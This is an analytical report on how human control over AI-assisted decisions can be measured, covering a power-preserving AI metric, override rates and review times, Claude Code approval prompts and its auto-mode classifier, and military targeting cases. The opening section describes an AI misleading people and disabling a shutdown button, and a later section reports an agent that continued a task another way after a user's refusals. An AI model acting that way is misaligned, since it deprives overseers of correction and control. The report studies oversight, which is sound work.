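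Their analysis of other simple situations also predicts good behaviour. A robot that maximised plain empowerment would offer people as many options as possible, while their robot would stop before the number of options became confusing. It would also ask people to confirm some commands. If people make mistakes 10% of the time and can wait, it would ask once before acting.

Heitzig and Potham also list effects that may be less welcome:

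- **Manipulating beliefs.** The AI might mislead people about how others will behave if accurate beliefs would leave everyone with less power. For example, it might tell a bank's nervous customers that nobody else is withdrawing money.
- **Resisting a pause or shutdown.** It would usually disable a button that destroys it, because people would permanently lose its help. It would usually leave a pause button working, but not if it expected people to press it too often or if its help added too much to their power.
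- **Gaining power itself.** Research that it does for people might produce findings that only the AI can understand and use.
- **Moving power around.** It might shift power from some people to others, or from one time to another.

They argue that it isn't clear whether these effects are undesirable, since the effects occur only when they increase total human power. That defence holds only if the metric measures power correctly, which is the point in doubt. A pause button also has a special role, because people use it to correct an AI whose model of their interests is wrong. If the AI can trade the button away for other benefits, people lose it in exactly the cases where the AI overrates its own usefulness.

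Some of these problems have partial remedies. Heitzig and Potham suggest a penalty for giving people false beliefs about each other. They would also have the AI maximise the metric only "softly", choosing high-scoring actions more often but not always, because the metric will almost certainly miss some aspects of power. This is a sensible precaution against Goodhart's law. They mention using the metric as a constraint instead, so that an AI with some other task must not let human power fall below its starting level. For an organisation that wants to preserve human control, a constraint seems safer than a target, provided the pause button is protected separately.

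### What data the measures need

To calculate the coalition metrics, an organisation needs a list of its decisions, the rule for each one, the people and AI systems with a say in it, and a record of how these change over time. Much of this is in company statutes, minutes and software permissions. But few boards give AI systems a vote, so counting by formal membership would show human coalitions almost everywhere and miss most of the influence that AI has through advice and agendas.

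Moon and Boudreaux say that no widely accepted metrics exist for tracking the erosion of human decision-making. In the RAND interview, Boudreaux suggests watching trends in how often people override AI recommendations, how much time they have to decide and how many tasks an AI system handles. These are mostly familiar proxies with known weaknesses, although a trend over several years is more informative than a single figure. The team is still developing "agency audits" that would assess how new AI models affect human decision-making. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) calls for a formal definition of gradual disempowerment in armed forces and, once the concept is clearer, studies over time to detect it.

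The closest thing to real data on coalition size comes from decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs), online groups whose members vote through a blockchain, usually in proportion to the tokens they hold. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) collects several studies of them. One covered more than 370 proposals at two large DAOs, Compound and Uniswap, and found that as few as three to five voters could determine the result of most votes. Another found that participation averaged 6.3% and that the top tenth of voters held 76.2% of the voting power. These figures measure the size of coalitions but not how many of their members are people, because a blockchain address doesn't show whether a person or an AI agent controls it. No current DAO enforces a limit on AI agents' share of the vote.

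Heitzig and Potham's metric needs much more: a list of possible goals, a model of how the organisation and its surroundings respond to each action, and a model of how people behave. The bank could get most of this by testing if there were only one employee and two buttons, but nobody has such models for a whole bank or a ministry. Heitzig and Potham say the approach still needs testing in large, safety-critical settings with real people, and they plan another paper on estimating the metric when it can't be calculated exactly.

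There is more evidence about individuals. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) describes itself as the first systematic large-scale study of disempowerment patterns in real conversations with AI assistants. It found cases where assistants wrote complete scripts for personal decisions involving people's values, and users appeared to follow the scripts word for word. In user feedback data, the potential for disempowerment increased over time, for uncertain reasons. The study doesn't cover how institutions make decisions.

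An experiment can measure influence that a list of members would miss. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin asked 50 practitioners of causal inference, the statistics of cause and effect, to analyse data with an AI agent and recommend a policy. For each of four analytical choices, the agent favoured one of two defensible options, selected at random. The participants didn't know this and could choose either option, but they chose the one the agent favoured 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. More than half rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's, and only 15% mentioned the agent when they justified their choices.

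By RAND's composition metric, each of these decisions was entirely human. In Oberman's model, 86% agreement with a randomly chosen option corresponds to an influence share of 0.72, because people who ignored the agent would still have agreed with it half the time by chance (0.72 + 0.28 × 0.5 = 0.86). That figure includes both participants who simply went along with the agent and those persuaded by its arguments, but Oberman's model covers only compliance. The bank could run a similar trial by randomly varying which decision the software recommends in cases where either is defensible. It would have to use copies of old files so that no real customer's account is frozen because of a random recommendation.

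## Approval rates, override rates and review times in working systems

Few organisations have the data that measures of power require, but many already log how often reviewers overrule a machine. To interpret that figure, an analyst needs three quantities that the log doesn't contain. Let *e* be the share of the machine's outputs that are wrong, *d* the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer rejects, and *f* the share of right outputs that the reviewer rejects. Then:

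override rate = *e*·*d* + (1 − *e*)·*f*

The term *e*·*d* covers mistakes the reviewer caught, and (1 − *e*)·*f* covers good recommendations the reviewer rejected. Very different reviewers can have the same total. Each reviewer in this table receives 10,000 recommended account freezes from the bank's fraud software and rejects 300 of them, an override rate of 3%.

| Reviewer | *e* | *d* | *f* | Wrong freezes stopped | Wrong freezes let through | Right freezes rejected |
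|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 3% | 100% | 0% | 300 | 0 | 0 |
| Misses half the mistakes | 6% | 50% | 0% | 300 | 300 | 0 |
| Rejects 3% at random | 3% | 3% | 3% | 9 | 291 | 291 |

A reviewer who misses half of the software's mistakes can have the same override rate as one who catches every mistake, if the first reviewer's software makes twice as many. A reviewer who overrides 3% of decisions at random would have a 3% override rate however good or bad the software was.

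A seeded-error test could estimate *d* and *f* directly. Without one, an audit that estimates *e* still sets an upper limit on *d*. Reviewers can't catch more mistakes than the number of outputs they reject, so *d* can be no higher than the override rate divided by *e*. If 10% of freezes are wrong and reviewers reject 1% of all freezes, they catch at most one mistake in ten. A higher override rate wouldn't by itself prove that they catch more, because they could be rejecting correct freezes.

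Changes over time are ambiguous for the same reason. If the bank's override rate falls from 6% to 3%, the software may be making half as many mistakes, or the reviewers may be catching half as many.

### Override rates in public agencies

Clerks in Polish job centres rarely overrode the software that profiled unemployed people. From 2014, the software scored each person's answers to 24 questions and assigned one of three profiles, which determined what help the person could get. Clerks could change the profile, but the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group, reported in 2015 that they had done so in only 0.58% of cases. At that rate, they could have caught half of the wrong profiles only if no more than about 1.2% of all profiles were wrong. A short questionnaire is unlikely to be that accurate, so the clerks probably let most mistakes through. Reasons suggested then included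 lack of time, fear of how supervisors would react and a belief that the software was objective.

Poland dropped the profiling in 2019 because of a court ruling, not because of the override rate. The Constitutional Tribunal had ruled in 2018 that a statute, rather than a ministerial regulation, had to specify which personal data job centres could collect for profiling.

Spanish police have used VioGén since 2007 to estimate the risk that a woman who reports violence by a partner or former partner will be attacked again. Officers answer a questionnaire, the system proposes a risk level, and that level determines how much protection the woman gets. Officials told the *New York Times* in 2024 that officers accept the proposed level about 95% of the time. Officers may raise the level but not lower it, so the remaining 5% includes only cases where they thought the system had underestimated the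 risk. Underestimates are the more dangerous mistake, but the figure doesn't show how often officers thought the level was too high.

In 2025 the Spanish interior ministry introduced VioGén 2, a new version that drops the lowest category, for cases with no appreciable risk. Removing it changes how often the system can be wrong and how often an officer has reason to disagree, so an acceptance rate for the new version wouldn't be comparable with the old 95%.

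Prisons in Catalonia use RisCanvi to estimate the risk that a prisoner will reoffend. The professionals who make the final parole decision don't have to agree with it. AlgorithmWatch's *In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled* reports that their evaluation seems to match the algorithm's in the great majority of cases. The Eticas Foundation, which audits algorithms, thinks staff mostly accept the score by default. That may be right, but staff also supply much of the information behind the score, so they would often agree with it even if they considered every case carefully.

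It is also hard to say when a risk score is wrong. The Eticas Foundation cites a small Catalan study in which 42.7% of prisoners whom RisCanvi had rated as a medium or high risk for violent offences did not reoffend. Those ratings were not necessarily mistakes, because if a tool gives 100 prisoners a 60% risk and 40 of them never reoffend, its estimate was exactly right. An auditor can check whether scores fit the results for a group, but usually can't pick out the individual scores that a good reviewer would have rejected.

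RisCanvi has changed since the period Eticas studied. Since 2016 it has distinguished between types of offence, such as violence against other inmates and violence against oneself (Euronews, 2024). The audit firm Dribia examined official data from 2015 to 2020 and found no serious discriminatory bias by age, gender or nationality, but it did find that the algorithm failed to detect that inmates under 30 who had been violent in prison were likely to reoffend. Staff who know about a specific weakness like this have a much better chance of correcting for it than staff told only to use their judgement.

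Ara's *A study warns that 80% of prisoners involved in violent incidents* (2025) reports that 5,785 of the 7,302 prisoners involved in violent incidents between 2017 and 2022 had no valid risk assessment at the time, either because nobody had done one or because it was more than six months old. The Catalan government planned to update the algorithm in 2025, but a better algorithm doesn't help prisoners who haven't been assessed. Override rates also leave out prisoners without a valid assessment, because they have no current score to override.

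Staff at a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate with the help of a tool that scores risk from 1 to 20. After the county introduced the tool in 2016, a technical fault miscalculated some of its inputs, so staff saw wrong scores for some families. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the scores staff saw with the correct ones. It found that staff were less likely to follow the tool's recommendation when the score was wrong, even though some overrides required a supervisor's permission.

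The accident let the researchers separate cases in which the machine was right from those in which it was wrong, which an ordinary override rate can't do. It doesn't show that staff caught most of the errors, but they could check the score against other information, including what the caller said and the family's records. The Polish clerks relied largely on the same interview that produced the profile.

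### Seconds per decision

Review time seems to show more directly whether anyone looked at a case. In March 2023, ProPublica reported that doctors at Cigna, an American health insurer, had rejected more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Software called PxDx checked whether a treatment was on Cigna's list for the patient's diagnosis, and doctors signed off on rejecting the mismatches in batches.

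Cigna replied that PxDx was a simple sorting tool and not AI, that it helped the company pay routine claims faster, and that it ran only after treatment and so didn't deny anyone care. Patients could still receive a bill. Some sued in California in 2023, and in March 2025 a federal judge dismissed part of the case and let the rest proceed.

Very different ways of working can produce the same average. If doctors spent two minutes on one claim in every hundred and no time on the other 99, the average would also be 1.2 seconds. Even then, almost no claims would have received a doctor's attention.

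Cigna's reply justifies using the software better than it justifies having doctors sign the refusals. If matching a treatment to a diagnosis is mechanical, doctors can check the list thoroughly once and the software can then apply it. But the company shouldn't present each refusal as a doctor's judgement about the patient's case.

A short review can be legitimate. An employee who sees that a suspicious transfer went to the customer's own savings account can reject a freeze in two seconds. An investigator who has spent an hour on a fraud ring may need only a moment for its tenth account, because they did most of the work while studying the other nine. A quick decision is also more acceptable if the person affected can easily get it reversed and loses little in the meantime.

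Review time is most useful when compared with the minimum time a review needs. Suppose judging a certain kind of freeze requires reading a 300-word summary. At 250 words a minute this takes 72 seconds, so an approval after five seconds is strong evidence that the employee didn't read it, unless they had seen the case before. An approval after 72 seconds proves little, since the employee may have been doing something else. Instead of an average, the bank could report the share of decisions that took less than the minimum, and the reasons for them. In military targeting, where lives are at stake, reported review times also raise the question of whether reviewers had time to judge the case.

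Elapsed time can rise even as reviewers pay less attention. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code that AI agents had submitted to projects on the code-sharing site GitHub. The share they approved rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of their reviews to 36.8% in the later half, and they left 22% fewer comments on specific lines in their last tenth of reviews than in their first. Yet the median time from submission to review grew from 3.9 hours to 13.5, probably because code waited longer in a queue. A manager who mistook this interval for review time would wrongly conclude that reviewers had become much more careful.

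Yu and colleagues think habituation fits these results best. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the same period, so reviewers hadn't become more lenient in general. Comments also declined most among reviewers whose approval rates rose most. However, better code would also lead to more approvals and fewer comments, and the researchers had no measure of whether the agents' code had improved.

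### How often people approve an agent's actions

AI agents can prompt people for approval far more often than a hotline or a prison does. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) found that 15 of 21 agent systems in use in April 2026 prompted people to approve some actions while the agent was working. A single task with a programming agent such as Anthropic's Claude Code can produce dozens of these prompts, one for each command or file change.

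Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026). Anthropic's earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, gave the figure as 93%. The increase could mean that the agent makes fewer bad requests or that users pay less attention.

Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for whole tasks. Anthropic takes this as a sign that people examine plans more closely than single commands. That may well be true, but a plan also contains more to disagree with. This makes *e* in the formula higher for plans, so users would reject them more often than commands even if they examined both equally closely.

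To test attention more directly, Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study without telling them what the study was measuring. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% among testers who had already answered at least 50 prompts.

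*Approval fatigue*, in which people stop paying attention because they have to approve too many things, would produce that decline. But testers who reached 50 prompts may have been faster clickers from the start. The testers also had no project of their own to lose, which may have made them less careful than real users. And Anthropic was using the results to justify replacing the prompts with an automatic check. Even so, the testers caught only 13.6% of such commands, and real users would have to catch them more than three times as often for the prompts to stop half.

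Together, the two figures suggest that most rejected commands are harmless. Suppose that one prompt in 1,000 is for a dangerous command and that users reject 13.6% of these. In 100,000 prompts, they would reject about 3,000 commands, of which only about 14 would be dangerous. The rest would be harmless commands that the user didn't want, for example because the agent had misunderstood the task. Rejecting those commands is a form of control, but it is poor evidence that the user would stop a command that deletes a database.

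The reasons developers give for stepping in are consistent with this. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 people who use coding agents. The most common reason for intervening, reported by 65%, was that the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction. Only 34% mentioned a risky or destructive command.

The 97% is the share of prompts that users approved, so it also leaves out every action that didn't trigger a prompt. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

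### Experienced users approve less and interrupt more

A separate Anthropic study from February 2026 compared new and experienced users of Claude Code. New users automatically approved every action in about 20% of sessions, and the share rose to more than 40% by the time users had had about 750 sessions, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions, according to Anthropic's text in The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026).

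Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise, from approving each action in advance, which leaves little need to interrupt, to letting the agent run and stopping it when it goes wrong. Claude Code asked for approval by default at the time, so new users keeping that default may explain part of the difference. People who disliked the agent may also have stopped using it before they became experienced.

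The experienced users approve fewer actions individually but interrupt more often, so they would appear to lose control in an approval log and gain it in an interruption log. Neither log shows whether they step in at the right moments. As with overrides, a person may interrupt often and still miss the worst mistakes. Interruptions also come after the agent has started work, so they are better suited to stopping a long task that has gone wrong than to preventing a single command that sends a password to a stranger.

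People who supervise closely in one way may not do so in another. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 105 developers said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote. Of these, 61% said they often approved at least one type of agent action without close review. The share among the other developers was 67%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Code review doesn't make up for approving actions without close review, because an agent can read a secret file or delete data without leaving a trace in the finished code.

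Developers who knew about the risks weren't more careful either. Among those aware of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some actions without close review, compared with 43% of the rest. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Developers who gave their agents more freedom also tended to examine requests less closely. These findings rely on self-reports, and the sample doesn't represent all developers.

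### What repeated approvals mean

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners about permission requests and then surveyed 115. Of those who answered the questions on permissions, just under half said they read requests carefully, about a third said they skimmed them, and a fifth said they approved them by default. A third also said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee, after seeing many similar requests, said, "I stopped caring." Another complained that having to click something every ten seconds defeated the purpose of working faster.

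Repeated approval may therefore reflect fatigue or a deadline instead of a settled preference. This is a problem for designs that use past approvals to determine what to allow in future. If the bank's software worked this way, an employee who hurried through 200 freeze approvals on a Friday afternoon would cause it to make later freezes without asking for approval.

But approving a request without looking closely is sometimes reasonable. Over 80% of the respondents to the permission questions were more willing to grant access when the agent was working in an isolated environment, where it can do only limited damage. A developer who sets up such an environment has already exercised control, much as a commander does by limiting where a weapon may operate. Later approvals add little control, so counting them as failures of oversight would be unfair.

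Sometimes the person has no realistic way to judge the request. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, analysed 290 public reports in which agents had misused files, or could have done so. They identified problems with user review as a contributing cause in 105. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt didn't show what the command would do to the files, and some reports had both problems. For example, a request to run a file called setup.py looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the file contains, which the user can't discover by reading the prompt more carefully.

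Rejections can be equally misleading. One practitioner interviewed by Salerno and colleagues refused several requests from an agent, which then stopped asking and continued the task in another way. The practitioner couldn't tell whether the new approach respected the refusals. A log of this session would show several overrides even if the agent did what the practitioner had tried to prevent. An auditor should therefore check whether a rejection prevented the effect as well as the action. People also need a way to specify whether they are refusing one command or the whole approach.

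### Whether fewer approvals mean more control

On 14 August 2026 Anthropic began making *auto mode* the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans. In this mode an AI classifier, rather than the user, checks whether most consequential actions are safe or risky. If the classifier blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer alternative or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the user has to approve actions again.

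The classifier blocked 937 (89.0%) of the 1,053 dangerous commands in the test. Testers had approved 800 of those, and they stopped only six of the commands that the classifier allowed. Requiring approval from both the classifier and the tester would have raised the share stopped to only 89.6%, so the prompts added very little protection for people who approve almost everything.

Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This evidence is weaker because users chose their own mode and may have chosen manual approval for riskier work.

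The programmer Simon Willison agrees that automatic checks are better than constant confirmations, but notes that 11% of the dangerous commands still got through. In an earlier evaluation by Anthropic, the classifier missed 17% of 52 real actions where an agent went beyond what the user wanted. It usually detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had consented to. For instance, it might treat a request to clean up some code as permission to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic said then that auto mode was arguably a step backwards for anyone who carefully checks every action, and it still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to live systems.

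A simple calculation shows why both positions can be right. Suppose that a filter passes only suspicious actions to a person and lets the rest proceed. Let *s* be the share of dangerous actions that it passes on, *d* the share that the person catches when approving everything, and *d′* the share the person catches among the actions that the filter passes on. The filter improves protection if:

*s*·*d′* > *d*

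With *s* at 89% and *d* at 13.6%, a tired reviewer would benefit from having fewer actions to approve if they caught a little over 15% of the dangerous ones that reached them. That would take only a slight gain in attention. A careful reviewer who already catches 95% would become less effective, because the filter never shows them 11% of the dangerous actions.

Attention doesn't necessarily improve with fewer prompts, however. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people without a software background supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Some participants approved every action, some relied on a model to review actions, and others set their own rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of spending money, sending information,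 deleting things and reading private information.

The rules reduced the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9, but participants who used them stopped only about 40% of the unwanted actions, compared with about 60% for those who reviewed every action individually. The automatic reviewer stopped about 54%. The main problem was that participants approved unwanted actions when asked, not that the rules allowed too much. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most unwanted actions still reached them, and 133 of the 148 that went ahead had a participant's explicit approval. Setting the rules also took time, so participants didn't reliably save any overall.

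Yan's experiment shows that removing some of the prompts isn't enough to reduce approvals of unwanted actions. It doesn't show why people who answered fewer prompts approved more of these actions, because Yan compared complete designs. An "ask" rule postpones the decision without giving the person who makes it any more information.

To get better-chosen approvals, systems would have to change what they ask users as well as how often they ask. *Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra and colleagues, 2026) presents ConLeash, a tool that offers limited permissions instead of a plain "always allow". If an agent wants to search for a price list, for example, the user can permit searches within the sales folder only. The agent can then search that folder again without asking, but must ask before searching anywhere else. In a study with 16 people, participants granted these limited lasting permissions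 3.5 times as often as they granted unlimited ones in the ordinary design. The study was small, but limited permissions have a clear advantage, because each answer also covers later cases that the user can foresee.

In YoloFS, a system by Zhong and colleagues, an agent works on a provisional version of the files. At the end, the user sees which files the agent would change, delete or rename and decides whether to make the changes permanent. The system still asks before the agent reads something sensitive, such as a password, because nobody can undo a leak. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as before, with fewer interruptions for the user. The bank could similarly let software prepare a group of freezes and show an employee the customers and consequences before any of them takes effect.

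Fewer approvals can therefore give people more control if each one concerns something they can understand and still change. But if the software selects which actions need approval and nobody checks the rest, people have less control, which is again the problem of agenda control. Occasionally reviewing a random sample of the actions that went ahead without approval would help detect this.

The override rate is a poor way to judge a filter that reduces the number of requests a reviewer sees. Suppose a reviewer receives 2,000 requests, 20 of them bad, and catches half of the bad ones without rejecting any good ones. The override rate is 0.5%. A filter then cuts the requests to 40, including 18 of the bad ones, and the reviewer again catches half. The override rate rises to 22.5%, although the reviewer is no more attentive and now stops nine bad requests instead of ten.

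## Case reports from military targeting

A case report reveals much more about a single decision than an override rate covering thousands, but little about the other decisions. If investigators can establish what an officer saw before approving an attack, how long the officer had and what a proper check would have taken, they can prove from a single case that someone approved an attack without controlling it. One such case is enough to refute a claim that human approval guarantees human control.

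Case reports can't show how often reviewers approve bad targets. Cases tend to become public when many people die or when someone talks to a journalist. When a reviewer rejects a bad target, there are no casualties to investigate. A bad approval may also stay hidden if no reporter can reach the site. The known cases could therefore make the problem look more or less common than it is.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

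During the invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. On 23 March 2003 a Patriot missile hit a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait and killed both crew members. On 2 April Patriot missiles destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 Hornet and killed the pilot.

A British defence ministry board of inquiry published its account of the first case in 2004. The Patriot crew were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when the software classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The crew sent the electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically and got no reply, probably because the Tornado's equipment had failed. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired in self-defence.

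The crew had the authority to hold fire, but they had little information to check the screen against. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they lacked the wider picture of the airspace that other units had. The army had also trained them to react quickly and trust the system, and had given them little practice at recognising false alarms. The board found that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its course changed. The crew lacked the information and time needed for meaningful human control, and their training had not made them fully competent to exercise it.

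In the Hornet's case, it is doubtful that anyone decided to fire. According to Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018), a false ballistic missile track appeared and an officer ordered a battery to bring its launchers to ready. The battery was in automatic mode, so readying the launchers was enough to make it fire. A log would contain an order from an identifiable officer, but the officer had not meant it as an order to attack.

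The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed the Patriot's performance in 2005 and described the way crews operated it as largely automatic. Automatic operation suits a heavy missile attack, but in this war the Patriots faced nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. With some 60 batteries deployed, friendly aircraft could have come into a battery's view millions of times, so even a very rare failure could kill someone. The board recommended more operator involvement, supported by new software, displays and training. Blaming the crews alone would have made them moral crumple zones, people who take the blame for the failures of a system they had limited control over.

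The board's count of flights allows the two shootdowns to be compared with the total number of flights, which few case reports make possible. The count doesn't show how often crews deferred to the software, because the software was right most of the time and deferring to it then did no harm. The automation also served a purpose, since the Patriots engaged all nine ballistic missiles.

### Lavender in Gaza

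A Patriot crew had a minute to decide because a missile might have been coming at them. Some Israeli officers choosing targets in Gaza reportedly took less than a minute, though they were under no such threat.

In April 2024 the Israeli outlets *+972 Magazine* and *Local Call* published an investigation by Yuval Abraham, based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. The officers said that a system called Lavender scored Gaza's residents by how closely they resembled known militants, and that at its peak it had marked about 37,000 people as suspects. They also said that early in the war, officers spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, mainly to confirm that the person was a man. One described having "zero added-value as a human". *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026) cites the investigation as evidence that soldiers served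 as a "rubber stamp".

The investigation also reported that the army had checked a random sample of several hundred names and found that about 10% were wrong. Suppose Lavender marks 1,000 people and 100 of them are not militants. An officer who checks only the target's sex will remove any women among the 100 and approve every man, including those marked by mistake. The override rate would then depend almost entirely on how many women the system had marked.

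The 10% is the error rate of Lavender's output before officers reviewed it. The error rate of the attacks could be lower if officers caught mistakes, or higher if the target had left the building or the phone the army was tracking had changed hands.

According to the officers, they lacked time and information when they approved targets. The army did not require them to look at the raw intelligence or find out why Lavender had marked someone, and in effect told them to treat its output as an order. Anyone under such an instruction has less authority to refuse than the approval procedure suggests.

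The army rejected this description. It said it doesn't use an AI system to identify terrorist operatives or to predict whether a person is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of people whom soldiers may attack. It said its directives require analysts to examine each target independently and verify that an attack would comply with international law and the army's additional restrictions.

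Some of this directly contradicts what the officers said, particularly about whether Lavender's output served as a target list. The rest may be compatible with their accounts, because an army can require an independent examination and its officers can skip it. Laurent Gisel of the International Committee of the Red Cross gives a reason to expect officers to do so. Interviewed in *AI Is Already 'Amplifying the Destruction' of War* (Gault, 2026), he observes that people trust systems more when they are tired, stressed or in a hurry, as soldiers at war normally are.

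If the six officers are truthful, approvals of this kind took place, but their accounts do not show what share of all approvals were of this kind. The army could do much to settle the question by letting an outside auditor examine a random sample of approvals, including how long each one took and which files the officer opened.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern city of Minab. A UN fact-finding mission counted 157 dead, including 123 children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Other counts differ somewhat.

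The evidence that an American missile hit the school is strong. In March, Turse (2026) wrote in *Pentagon Report* that a military "targeting error" had led to the strike. Shalev (2026) reports in *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* that in May the head of US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, conceded that the Pentagon's inquiry "correlated" the strike with an American missile. By September the US military had still not officially acknowledged responsibility, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*.

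American and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets within 24 hours with the help of the Maven Smart System, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). Maven, built by Palantir, analyses data from satellites, drones, sensors and intelligence reports to identify possible targets.

Keating writes that outdated information fed into the system likely led to the strike. Unnamed sources gave Bloomberg a more specific account. The only source for it here is a Russian state broadcaster's report, *Bloomberg узнало об ошибках США перед ударом по школе в Иране* (Шафирко, 2026). Years before the war, an analyst reportedly noticed that the site had changed and recorded this in a digital tool. The tool was not connected to the official database the military uses to select targets, so the information never reached commanders.

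The UN mission's findings are harsher. According to The Jerusalem Post's *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*, the mission said the United States had relied on inadequately verified intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site, and had failed to update its targeting data. The mission considered this worse than negligence because it believed the attackers knew of a substantial risk of hitting a civilian building. President Trump had said in June that "nobody" attacked the school on purpose, which does not answer the mission's accusation of recklessness.

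Maven's part in the decision and the quality of the human review remain in dispute. The Pentagon opened an inquiry in March and interviewed service members involved, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, but it had published no findings by late October. David Petraeus, a retired American general, said that month that AI had helped with targeting and that he believed a person had made the final decision. EconoTimes presents this as Petraeus's own assessment.

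Petraeus may well be right that a human made the final call, but that would tell us little about whether humans had control. If the file described a military compound, the approving officer could have studied it for an hour and found nothing wrong. The officer would have lacked accurate information about the target, which is a condition for control. If the target list stayed the same after the site became a school, tracking also failed.

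No public account identifies the officer who approved the strike or how long the officer had to decide. That time can't be calculated from the pace of the strikes either. One officer approving 1,000 targets in a row over 24 hours would have had about 86 seconds for each, while 50 teams sharing the work could have had 72 minutes for each. Staff may also have prepared many of the targets long before the war. The pace matters more in judging whether anyone had time to confirm that 1,000 existing files were still accurate.

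### Why one strike gives no error rate

According to *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), an opinion article, Maven supported almost all of 13,500 American strikes in Iran. One wrongful strike in 13,500 would be a rate of 0.007%, but that figure assumes that all the others hit their intended targets, which nobody has shown. Even the number of known errors is in dispute. The UN mission also blamed the United States for a strike on a sports centre in the city of Lamerd that killed or injured 22 civilians, while Central Command says it launched no strikes into Lamerd that day.

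A comparison across many strikes comes closer to answering the question of frequency. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, examined early American use of AI targeting in Somalia. Harm to civilians increased when the military introduced AI, and Shabibi found no evidence that AI had reduced it. This gives some reason to doubt claims that AI makes war more precise, but it doesn't establish that AI caused the increase, since the military could also have changed its tactics, rules or number of strikes in the same period.

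### The report about a Chinese ship

In September 2026 the American broadcaster CNN reported that a false intelligence report had nearly led American forces to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East that spring. Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, describes how the error spread:

1. A Special Operations Command analyst asked a chatbot about intelligence related to the ship's cargo manifest.
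2. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and concluded that the ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme.
3. The analyst used AI again to turn this into a standard intelligence report, which then circulated within the military.
4. Forces prepared to intercept the ship. Armed personnel were getting ready to board, and military aircraft were already in the air.
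5. Officials looked more closely at the report, found that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo and stopped the operation.

One of CNN's sources called the report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war". CNN's story relies on four unnamed sources, and the Pentagon did not respond to CNN's questions. CNN could not determine what the ship was carrying.

No public account identifies who approved the preparations. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* reports that commanders treated the document as accurate, and it looked like any other report. They had the authority and, as it turned out, the time to stop the operation, but they did not know where the central claim had come from. The executive in Hill's example, who read a recommendation without its conditions, was in a similar position.

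Keating calls the episode a textbook example of automation bias. The term fits the analyst, who accepted the chatbot's answer and passed it on, but it fits the commanders less well because they apparently didn't know the answer came from a machine. Training the commanders to be sceptical of AI would not have helped unless someone had labelled the report as AI-generated. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former US Air Force intelligence officer, told Keating that poor intelligence officers failed to question their sources long before AI, but that AI makes it easier to be confident while seeing less of where the data comes from.

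The case also shows that people can still catch a mistake late. A boarding takes time to prepare, and commanders can call it off until the last moment, so the officials had a chance to examine the report. They would have had much less chance if the report had led to a missile strike. CNN's sources said similar errors had happened before and the armed forces have no common guidelines for catching AI mistakes when identifying targets. They gave no number, so the frequency remains unknown.

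### Checks that reach further than the approval

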